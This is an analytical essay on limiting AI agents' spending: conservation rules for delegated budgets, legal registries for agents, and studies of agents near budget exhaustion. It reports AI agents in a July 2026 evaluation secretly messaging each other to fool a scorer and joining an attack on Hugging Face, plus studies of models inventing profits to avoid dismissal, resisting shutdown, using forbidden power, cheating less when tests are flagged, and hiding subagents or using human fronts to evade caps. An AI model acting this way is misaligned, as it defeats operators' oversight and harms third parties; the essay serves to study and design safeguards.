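Per-agent budgets limit a group's total spending only if something also limits the number of agents. If n agents have a budget of b each, they can spend nb in total. An operator who starts all the agents can work out that total beforehand, but if agents can start other agents, they choose n themselves. Suppose every agent gets a new budget of $100 and can start two more agents. The original agent and ten generations of descendants could then number 2,047 and spend $204,700 without any agent exceeding its budget.

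Splitting also multiplies any benefit offered once per customer. Suppose a cloud company gives each new customer 20 dollars' worth of free computing. One agent with 100 dollars can claim the offer once. A hundred subagents with 1 dollar each could claim 2,000 dollars' worth if the company treated them as separate customers.

### Passing a budget down

The remedy for the extra spending is to take every subagent's budget out of its parent's. If an agent with budget B spends s itself and gives its subagents b_1 to b_k, the rule is

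s + b_1 + … + b_k ≤ B,

and each subagent has to follow the same rule with its own subagents. Suppose the conference agent has 100 dollars. It keeps 30, gives 30 to an agent that books the hall, and gives 40 to an agent that invites speakers. The speakers' agent keeps 15 and passes 25 to a translator. Together they can spend 30 + 30 + 15 + 25 = 100 dollars, and further layers would only divide the same 100 dollars more finely.

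Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, call this kind of rule a conservation law. They begin with a case from late 2025, in which two of the four agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and cost 47,000 dollars. To prevent such failures, they give each agent a contract with seven parts, written C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). The translator's contract might look like this:

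| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The input | Ten abstracts in French |
| O | The required output | Ten abstracts in English |
| S | The tools and skills the agent may use | A dictionary |
| R | A budget for each resource | 25 dollars and 100,000 tokens |
| T | The start time and maximum duration | One hour from noon |
| Φ | The test of success | A checker accepts nine of the ten |
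| Ψ | What ends the contract regardless | Any budget runs out, or the operator cancels |

An orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, writes a contract for each worker, and the workers' budgets must not total more than the orchestrator's own. It can divide the budget equally, by the expected difficulty of each task, or by what the workers request. It typically holds back 10 to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs. When a worker finishes, its unspent budget returns to a shared pool. The worker must have stopped spending by then, or two agents could spend the same budget, as can happen when agents read one balance at the same moment.

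Money and tokens can be divided in this way, but a deadline can't. Ten workers that inherit a one-hour deadline can do ten hours of work in parallel. An operator can prevent this by listing computing time as a resource in R, so that each of the ten gets six minutes.

Ye and Tan compared eight major frameworks for building agents and found that all could limit an agent's steps and running time, but none had a conservation rule for delegated budgets.

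### Testing the contracts

They then ran four experiments with two of Google's lighter models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite:

| Task | Trials | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing code | 70 problems | 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds of revision, against no token limit and 6 rounds | Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and success from 60.0% to 52.9% |
| Research by three agents | 50 topics | A divided budget, against none | The agents' budgets never added up to more than the total |
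| Logic puzzles | 50 puzzles | Three levels of reasoning effort, with time limits of 30, 60 and 90 seconds | Agents solved 70%, 76% and 86% |
| Messages for a crisis | 24 scenarios | A quality threshold and a limit on revisions, against neither | 23% fewer tokens at similar quality |

The token budget probably had little to do with the 90% saving on code. Agents with contracts used only 7% of their 50,000 tokens on average. They also had half as many rounds of revision, and their prompts showed how much of the budget was left, either of which could explain the saving. The contracts did get rid of very long runs. The standard deviation of token use, a measure of how widely runs differ, fell from about 73,000 to about 3,200. The drop in success was not statistically significant, though 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. In the crisis experiment, one agent without a contract kept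 evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything.

Only the research experiment divided a budget among workers. One agent gathered material, another analysed it and a third wrote the report, with at most 100,000 tokens between them. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation rule in 50 trials, but this refers to the budgets handed out, which the software can check by addition, and not to what each agent used. One agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 before the software halted it, because the software could count a call's tokens only after the call ended. If the other two agents had already received the remaining 60,000, the group could have used 116,000. A 15% reserve would have fallen 1,000 tokens short of covering the overrun. The software therefore needs to reserve tokens before each call as well as apply the conservation rule.

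### Subagents that nobody declares

The experimenters' software set up all three research agents, so it could add their resource use together. The conservation rule depends on knowing which agents to count together. It covers a subagent only if the parent agent declares it, and an agent seeking more resources has a reason not to declare its subagents.

An undeclared subagent can break the limit on spending if it earns money. If it earns nothing, the limit holds. When the conference agent sends 20 dollars to a program it has secretly started elsewhere, the agent's meter records the 20 dollars, and the program can spend them only once. In the earlier trading example, a gross cap of 100 dollars left the agent with 110. If the agent instead sends its 100 dollars to an undeclared subagent that reinvests everything, the subagent has 11,739 dollars after 50 trades, and the agent's meter still reads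 100. Armstrong's objection to impact penalties, that a subagent can gain the power its maker appears not to have, therefore applies to budgets too.

Agents can also combine their budgets without moving any money, by sharing what they have made. The tool in the earlier example costs 20 units to build. An agent with exactly 20 units could build it but would have nothing left for using it, so it does better without the tool and collects a reward of 80. Ten such agents working separately collect 800. If one of them spends its whole budget building the tool and lets the other nine use it, those nine collect 240 each, or 2,160 in total. The group spends 200 units in both cases and no agent exceeds its 20, but sharing the tool raises the return on each unit from 4 to 10.8.

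The agent that builds the tool gets no reward, so a group can pool its budgets this way only if some agents will give up their own reward for the others, as some did in July 2026.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its runs of ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit software flaws. It launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Each run had its own allowance, some large enough to last for days. The fullest account of what the agents did together is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two researchers to OpenAI for six days, along with one from Redwood Research.

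They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages. By 13 July these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to fool the program that scored their work. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly because they hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

The agent that started the main message board, which called itself PHASEONE10841, had concluded that its task was impossible. Roughly ten hours after the board began, a newcomer with the same task announced that it had a much larger budget left. PHASEONE10841 decided that the newcomer could take over its research and sent it a compressed file of notes. The newcomer noticed that it could skip one inspection because PHASEONE10841 had already done it. The newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of agents, and 9 of 30 runs that METR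 sampled had received work that came from it directly or through others. A token meter records very little use for such a handover, since writing and reading notes takes far fewer tokens than doing the original work.

Agents with little budget left were also used for experiments likely to crash them or make them fail their tasks. An agent that is about to stop anyway loses little by taking such a risk, and the result may help hundreds of others. The successor often appointed a long-running agent to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer's run ended right after its test, and the other agents warned each other not to repeat it.

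An agent with a very large budget also volunteered to end its run, because it believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing. Another agent prepared an experiment but removed it minutes before submitting, because it decided that the risk to its own task was too high.

The allowances seem to have worked as limits on single runs. Agents treated them as fixed and planned around what they had left. But running out of budget probably doesn't explain the largest stop, when many agents ended at once around 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process killed them, partly because it saw no agents discussing a time when many budgets would run out together.

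The size of the allowances mattered too. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it gave agents different numbers of reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working through a problem, and that agents with more of them were more likely to join the message board. Smaller allowances would therefore probably have kept some agents off it. Tasks that no model had ever solved also contributed. They were 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task and a large allowance has a reason to look for another way to pass and plenty of tokens to use in looking.

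No single allowance limited the joint project, because the work could move to whichever agents still had budget. The project's notes and tools also outlasted the agents that made them. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and adopted earlier agents' method of signing messages. The agents also used computing that a stranger had rented from a cloud company, and that use doesn't count against an allowance of reasoning tokens.

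METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it were very long-lived. Some experiments produced results only after the agent running them had stopped, so a lone agent could never have used them. In such cases, 1,200 agents with one unit of budget each can do things that one agent with 1,200 units can't.

A conservation rule for the whole evaluation would have limited total spending, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the project. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents with equal allowances, the 1,200 on the message board would have held only 6% of the total, so a cap high enough for the evaluation would also have left enough for them. To limit the project, a cap would have had to cover only the agents working together, and OpenAI hadn't expected any agents to work together.

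The incident is much weaker evidence that agents will pool budgets to gain power, because these agents mostly wanted to pass a test. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it. It labelled 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR had no time to check these labels in detail, and it relied heavily on AI agents to read the records.

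It is also unclear how much the agents gained by pooling. They duplicated work and got in each other's way, and by 13 July they still hadn't found a general method of fooling the scorer. Other models may also cooperate less readily. OpenAI says that a research model it had trained for persistence and collaboration drove most of the activity. It trains its leading models to share work with subagents through an official tool, and believes that they extended this habit to improvised channels.

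### A legal owner for every agent

If a cap has to cover all the agents that work together, somebody has to determine which agents those are. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a legal answer, the algorithmic corporation (A-corp), which humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would record its owners and its digital keys. The AI system that holds the main key could give other agents keys with narrower powers, for example to make purchases of up to $100. Sellers would check each key against the registry, and a purchase outside the key's limits would fail.

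Anything an agent does with a valid key legally counts as the A-corp's action, so the A-corp can't blame a rogue subagent. Nobody has to decide whether seventeen copies of a model are one agent or seventeen. The registry doesn't exist yet, although Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations partly governed by software.

Arbel and colleagues argue that this would give the law leverage over the agents themselves. They expect agents to respond to fines because of instrumental convergence, which is also the usual reason to fear that agents will gather resources. An agent needs resources for almost any goal, and computing power to run at all, so whoever controls its resources can influence what it does. If an A-corp's agents cause harm, a court can take the A-corp's money and so make its goals harder to achieve. The agent with the main key then has a reason to watch its subagents and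 to give wide powers only to those that share its goals. A-corps that choose their subagents badly would lose their assets and disappear.

Ownership also works rather like the conservation rule. A new copy of an agent starts with no property, so the original has to give it a share of the A-corp's assets and can no longer use that share itself. But an A-corp has no cumulative budget. Its assets may grow without limit if it trades well, and Arbel and colleagues count this growth among the incentives to obey the law. A lawmaker who wanted a ceiling would have to cap the A-corp's spending or holdings, and the cap would cover every agent that uses the A-corp's keys.

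Such a cap would give agents a reason to split into several A-corps. If each A-corp could spend $10,000, a second one would double the total. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registering and funding each one to discourage this, and point out that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T's subsidiaries have no spending caps, so it doesn't have the same reason to split. A cap on each human owner would be harder to get around, and the registry would already hold the owners' names.

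The leverage is also weakest over agents with the smallest budgets. An A-corp with 100 dollars can lose only 100 dollars, however much harm it does. Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay if they gave it too little capital, but that puts pressure on the owners, not the agent.

Hidden subagents are a harder test. A subagent without a key couldn't rent a computer from a seller who follows the rules. Arbel and colleagues compare a stolen copy of a model with no computing power to DNA in a test tube. They accept that some sellers would rather not know who is buying, and propose penalties for those who fail to check. This would hinder a hidden subagent that has to buy what it needs, but the agents in July ran on allowances from OpenAI and took other resources without paying. A break-in bypasses the seller's key check. Tracing the agents also took time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack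 on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

The proposal deals better with agents that work together openly. If all the ExploitGym agents had belonged to one A-corp with substantial assets, harm by any of them would have put those assets at risk. That might influence agents that care about the group, even if they are willing to end their own runs. But a fine does not influence agents that expect to stop within days and have no use for the A-corp's money.

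An agent could get around the registry more simply by using a human intermediary. Under the proposal, people who buy things for themselves face no new checks, so an agent could pay someone to rent a server in their own name and hand over the password. To the seller, that person would look like an ordinary customer. If the agent paid 100 dollars from the A-corp's account, the payment would count towards a cap on outlays and leave a record. But any money later earned with the server would nominally belong to the person who rented it, so a cap on the A-corp's holdings wouldn't cover it. If the agent persuaded the person to help for free, there would be no payment to count or record. Lawmakers could punish people who act as fronts for agents, but investigators would first have to tell them apart from everyone else who rents a server.

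## How does an agent behave as its budget runs out?

During the July 2026 incident, agents near the end of their allowances volunteered for experiments likely to crash them, since they had little left to lose. A budget can change what an agent tries to do as well as how much it can do. The spending limit still holds, but an agent can do damage or waste a lot of work with its last few dollars.

### An agent that stops for good at zero

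Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study this with a model called the survival bandit. In each round, an agent picks an action that changes its balance b by a reward R, which may be negative. The balance can't fall below zero, so the change the agent experiences is max(−b, R), and once the balance reaches zero the agent stops for good. Gains refill the balance, so this is a form of net accounting. The agent maximises its expected total over a fixed number of rounds and has no liking or dislike for risk as such. To this agent, an action is worth

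E[max(−b, R)] + E[value of the remaining rounds, or 0 if the agent has stopped].

An agent with 10 dollars has a reason to be reckless, because it loses 10 dollars whether the bill comes to 10 or 100. It also has a reason to be cautious, because if it has to stop, it loses everything it could have gained later. The principal, meaning the person or company the agent works for, may have different incentives, since they may have to pay the rest of the bill and can often start another agent.

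In one of the paper's examples, an agent with 1 dollar and one round left chooses between two coins. The silver coin always pays 1 dollar, while the golden coin wins or loses 10 dollars with equal probability. Silver brings the agent's balance to 2 dollars. Gold brings it to 11 or zero, an average of 5.50. A principal who has to pay the other 9 dollars of a lost bet ends up with 11 or −9, an average of 1.

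| Rounds left | Agent's best first choice | Agent's expected final balance | Principal's result from the agent's plan | Principal's result from silver throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gold | $5.50 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 3 | Gold | $6.88 | $1.25 | $4.00 |
| 10 | Silver | $11.00 | $11.00 | $11.00 |

With ten rounds left, starting with gold would lower the agent's expected balance from 11 dollars to 10, because half the time it would lose the other nine rounds. The agent therefore doesn't start with gold, which is what its principal wants, but only because it has more rounds to lose.

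A long future can also make an agent too cautious. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant has to stop if its user's accumulated satisfaction falls to zero. Asking the user for more detail always adds 1 point. A moderate answer adds 10 points with a probability of 90% and otherwise loses 20. A very detailed answer adds 10 with a probability of 95% and otherwise loses 100. The three options add 1, 7 and 4.5 points on average, so the moderate answer is best for the user. But with 10 points left and one round to go, the assistant can lose at most 10. The options are then worth 1, 8 and 9 points to it, so it gives the very detailed answer.

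Now suppose that the later rounds are worth V points to an assistant that survives, whatever its balance. Asking for more detail is then worth 1 + V points, the moderate answer 8 + 0.9V and the very detailed answer 9 + 0.95V. The assistant gives the very detailed answer if V is below 160 and asks for more detail if V is above 160. It never gives the moderate answer, even though a principal who bears the full losses and can replace a stopped assistant would always want it to.

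### The theorems and the remedies

Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. An agent with a large enough balance always chooses the action with the highest average reward. It is enough for the balance to cover the largest possible loss in every remaining round. With a small balance and few rounds left, the agent tends to choose whichever action looks best if one ignores its bad outcomes. With a small balance and many rounds left, it tends to choose the action most likely to keep it going. Let β be the safest action's advantage in the probability of surviving the next round, and ε the immediate reward the agent gives up by choosing it. The agent plays safe if

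β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min)/v_max,

where v_max and v_min are the most and the least that the remaining rounds could be worth to a surviving agent. In the assistant example β is 0.05, ε is 8 and both values equal V, which again gives a threshold of 160. A second theorem gives a similar condition for surviving to the end.

A heavier penalty for the bad outcome does not deter an agent that would already lose its whole budget. If the very detailed answer risked losing 1,000 points instead of 100, an assistant with 10 points would still lose only 10. The principal can instead reward an alternative. In the last round, a bonus of more than 8 points for asking would make the assistant ask. This method is guaranteed to work only if some action shares no possible outcomes with the one the principal wants to prevent. The principal can also make the agent plan further ahead, but in the assistant example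 this makes the assistant too cautious instead of reckless.

Reservation prevents the recklessness if the meter can calculate the possible loss in advance. Suppose the assistant's points were dollars and it had $25 left in the final round. Without reservation, it would prefer the very detailed answer, worth $8.25 to it, to the moderate one, worth $7. Reservation would block the very detailed answer, which could cost $100, and allow the moderate one. With only $10 left, both would be blocked, so the operator also has to leave the agent some spare budget.

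The theoretical model assumes a single resource and an agent that knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly. Ornia and colleagues tried the coin game on five language models, as an illustration rather than a measurement. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. With three rounds, the three reasoning models chose gold and the other two chose silver. When the prompt asked for a quick answer, the reasoning models also chose silver. The prompt told the models to maximise expected returns but didn't say what would happen to an unpaid debt. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the debt as cancelled in its three-round answer but counted the full loss in the last round of its ten-round answer. The tests show that models can find the reckless option, but they are poor evidence that models would take it with an operator's money.

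### Do language models keep track of their budgets?

An agent can't plan for the end of its budget unless it can estimate how much of that budget its remaining work will use. Language models are often bad at this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to limit its reasoning to a given number of tokens. With a limit of 256, it used 433 on average and went over on 82.5% of problems. With a limit of 512, it used 667, and with 1,024, it used 735. A larger model from the same family behaved similarly, so in these models the length of the reasoning seems to depend more on the problem than on the requested limit. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a very low stated limit, such as 10 tokens, can lead to longer answers than a reasonable one.

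*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can estimate how much more of their budget they will need. The researchers recorded five models doing four kinds of task, including repairing software and managing a warehouse. They then replayed each record and, at every step, asked the same model either to give a range for the resources it would still use or to say that it could no longer finish. All five models underestimated more often than they overestimated, on every task. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and mostly recognised failure only in the last fifth of the run.

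Late warnings are still useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model predicted failure would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An operator could use such predictions to save money, but they can't replace a hard budget, because an agent with a reason to keep going could simply predict success.

### Does showing the budget help?

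Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, found that showing an agent its remaining budget changes its behaviour. They gave web-search agents a limit on calls to each tool. Raising the limit from 30 to 100 hardly changed an ordinary agent's behaviour, with searches per question rising only from 13.8 to 14.2. They then added a running count of calls used and remaining. With a limit of 10, this raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, about what the ordinary agent achieved with a limit of 100, at 31% less cost. But showing an agent its budget can also lead it to use more of that budget. At the same limit of 10, the agent with the count spent 6.8 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for the agent without it.

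Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* and found no benefit from telling agents their budget. Their agents repaired short programs, and the main comparison used 136 tasks with four runs each. The cap of 1,532 tokens allowed about two attempts. Some agents received a sentence stating the budget, and others received an unrelated sentence of similar length as a placebo.

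| Condition | Programs repaired | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 |

The cap cut token use by 94% and the repair rate by 20 percentage points. The repair rate was 4.4 points higher when the agent was told its budget, but slightly higher still when it was given an unrelated sentence as a placebo. The difference between the two was small enough to be chance, so the gain isn't evidence that stating the budget helped. A countdown after every attempt didn't help either.

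Both studies may be right about their own settings. An agent with two attempts has little to plan, while one with dozens of searches can decide which leads to follow. Nabi and colleagues also suggest that agents can count their remaining actions more easily than their tokens. However, Liu and colleagues gave their agents advice on how to behave at different budget levels along with the count, and they had no placebo, so some of the gain may have come from the advice or the extra text. Nabi and colleagues used small open models, and nobody has repeated their test with the strongest models.

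Stronger models also struggle when a budget they know about is very tight. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) gave five models $1 to $50 worth of tokens per accounting task. Claude Fable 5, whose tokens are expensive, scored 55.2% with $50 but 11.8% with $1, when it scored zero on 38.8% of its tasks. With budgets above $1, models typically left some of the money unspent, so they weren't using tokens just because they had them.

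### Agent in a Bottle

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents manage a budget over a long task. Each agent had to label millions of items, such as product listings, with 5 million tokens, ten hours and one graphics processor. Running the language model on every item would have far exceeded this budget, so the agent had to build a method that used fewer resources, such as a program or a small trained model. It could check its remaining tokens and time at any point, and was told that the run would end when either ran out.

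Ten models each did three tasks twice. Of the 60 runs, 21 hit the token cap, and eight of those ended without the required output. In one of the 21, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it needed to watch its budget but didn't work out how much of it a script would use before launching it. The script labelled thousands of items through paid calls, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

The researchers compared each run's score with the score the model got by answering a sample of 1,000 items one at a time. In 48 of the 60 runs, the agent's solution scored clearly lower. They then repeated the 21 capped runs, giving the agents the same budget but not stopping them when they reached it, and 47 of the 60 still fell short. Some agents did much better without the cap, however. Claude Opus 5's score at detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

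Poor decisions explain much of the rest. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite looked at the first 49 lines of a file, concluded that the file had no more, and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. In all, agents ended 39 of the 60 runs themselves. An agent determined to keep running would not have stopped, although these tasks offered little reason to continue after submitting an answer.

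### Scarcity and threats

In other experiments, a model that runs out of resources dies or is dismissed. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed two agents side by side in a simulated world with little energy and no food. Each could share its energy, or kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably only six trials per condition.

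Masumori and Ikegami think models learn survival reasoning from human writing, which contains a lot of it. A simpler explanation is that the models were role-playing, but the evidence for this is mixed. Adding one sentence that described the situation as a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7% and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 50%. In another test, several models that always obeyed an instruction to collect treasure by a safe route obeyed in only a third of trials when they had to cross lethal poison. But refusing may have been a sensible approach to the task, since a dead agent can't collect treasure.

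In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) varied how scarce power was. Four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or a forbidden supply that, according to the prompt, powered hospitals and homes. Scarcity substantially increased use of the forbidden supply in nearly half of the 11 models. Some models almost never used it, while others used it even when they had enough power to survive, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the size of the budget.

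In *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a model managed a company's accounts and learned that it would lose its job after consecutive losses. Four models reported correctly in both profitable years. In the third year of losses, three of them invented a profit in four runs out of five, and the fourth did so in two out of five. The threat of dismissal was also present in the profitable years, so this comparison doesn't show whether the models invented profits to avoid dismissal or to avoid reporting bad results.

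Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 written dilemmas and asked for one thought to show users and another to keep hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its hidden ones. The second figure is weak evidence of what the model would do, because asking for a hidden thought invites it to invent a sinister one. The researchers' better evidence is that adjusting a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation changed how often models chose the harmful option.

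In the SysAdmin tests, a threat of termination did not increase power-seeking. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, reports that some models interfered with their own limits to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes such behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided attempt to complete its main task, and reports that it disappeared once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

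The difference between these explanations matters less to operators than it might seem, because even an agent that is only trying to finish its task has a reason to seek a larger budget. But if clear instructions remove most of the problem in present models, operators should give them and keep the hard budget in case the instructions fail.

### Showing, stopping and saving

On a long task, an operator should probably show the agent its remaining budget so that the agent can leave enough to finish. A hard budget still works when the agent knows its balance. However, an agent that knows it is about to stop may gamble. Reservation prevents bets that the balance can't cover. The operator could also hold back part of the budget for handing in results, for example by ending ordinary work after 4.5 million of 5 million tokens. This might have allowed some of the eight runs that delivered nothing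 to hand in results.

An agent loses less by running out if that ends only its current task rather than the agent itself. It then has less reason to be overcautious or to resist the stop, but also less reason to avoid gambles. In the assistant example, reducing V from 200 to 50 changes the choice from asking for more detail to the very detailed answer. Ending only the task therefore works best together with reservation and a lifetime total that new tasks don't reset. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* discusses the more radical idea of giving an AI the main goal of being turned off. Such an agent wouldn't try to preserve its budget, but if running out were the quickest way to be turned off, it might waste the money on purpose.

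Carrying over unspent budget rewards thrift but lets an agent save up. If it receives 100 dollars per task and spends 60, it will have saved 800 dollars after 20 tasks and can spend 900 on the next. If unspent money expires instead, the agent has little reason not to spend it on attempts that will probably fail, or on something that outlasts the task, such as a year's server rental. The safer rule for limiting power is to return unspent money to the operator and cancel any rentals when the task ends. The agent then can't accumulate money or rentals, though a task that turns out to need more than 100 dollars will have to wait for the operator's approval.

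## How much can a fixed budget buy?

An operator who reclaims unspent money after each task still has to decide how much to give the agent for the next one. The answer depends on the greatest value the agent can gain from a dollar of metered spending, which is r in the bookkeeping inequality. The operator doesn't choose r, which depends on the agent's skill, on prices and on which actions the agent can take, so r can rise while the budget stays the same.

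### Agents that earn money

Andon Labs is a research group that gives AI models businesses to run. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, finds wholesalers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

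The balances below are averages over several runs. Most come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a November report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the starting 500 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33 |
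| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

The table shows how much the return depends on the agent. Starting with 500 dollars each, Grok 4.3 lost nearly everything and Grok 4.7 ended with 21 times that amount. Andon Labs' trend line for the best models rises by 822 dollars a month, so an estimate of r based on one model soon goes out of date. The multiples in the table aren't values of r, because the test uses net accounting and the models could reinvest their takings.

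The return also depends on which spending counts against the budget. A simulated year costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. If only those fees counted, Sol would have gained about $134 for each dollar of fees and Astra about $19.

Claude Fable 5.2 did worse partly because it traded timidly. Its orders were too small for wholesale prices, and it bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It also identified the setting as a test, recalled from a paper how the simulator sets demand for each product, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap.

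A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports some quick, tentative experiments with a task designed to tempt the model to cheat. The model cheated 34% of the time, but 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark.

A high score on Vending-Bench shows that a model can bargain, reinvest and keep a business going over thousands of messages, but not that it can find a market, because the simulator provides the machine, the site and customers who buy according to a formula. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in December 2026, models had to invent their own businesses and sell to real people. Three models each started five businesses with 1,000 dollars per business and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real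 Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and that the model running it could start subagents.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money. Together they took in 826 dollars and lost 2,742, which implies that they spent about 3,568 dollars and earned back 23 cents per dollar, before the cost of running the models. Astra lost the least because it was the least active. It calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, but Andon Labs attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

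These losses are weak evidence that agents can't earn money. New businesses often need more than three days to recover their costs, and the rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers. Fable sold to 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same costs, its five businesses would have lost about $14 each.

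Agents have done better when someone gave them premises and customers. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Under its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that Claudius made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

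For the second phase, Anthropic used stronger models, gave Claudius software to track customers, and added machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared over the phase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that people could still manipulate Claudius and that legal problems remained. The improvement came from better tools as well as better models, so an operator who gives an agent new software may raise r without changing the budget.

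*Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, May 2026) reported on an agent with a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. This is another case where an agent attracted real customers once it had somewhere to serve them, though a busy café isn't necessarily profitable.

### Falling prices

Even if an agent earns nothing, a fixed number of dollars buys more capable work each year. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, replies to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that recent training methods mainly raise the cost of running models. Epoch AI accepts much of his framework but argues that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. gu-log's summary of the exchange, *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), reports Epoch AI's figure for the decline as roughly five- to tenfold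 a year.

At the lower rate, 100 dollars buys work that would have cost 500 dollars a year earlier and 2,500 dollars two years earlier. At the higher rate, the two-year figure is 10,000 dollars. To keep the cap equally tight, an operator would have to cut it to between 1 and 4 dollars after two years.

Prices fall much faster for some tasks than for others. Across six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest declines were also the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

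Prices per token have fallen more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that they fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier, or fell by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year, respectively. The price of a given capability can fall faster because newer models also do more with each token.

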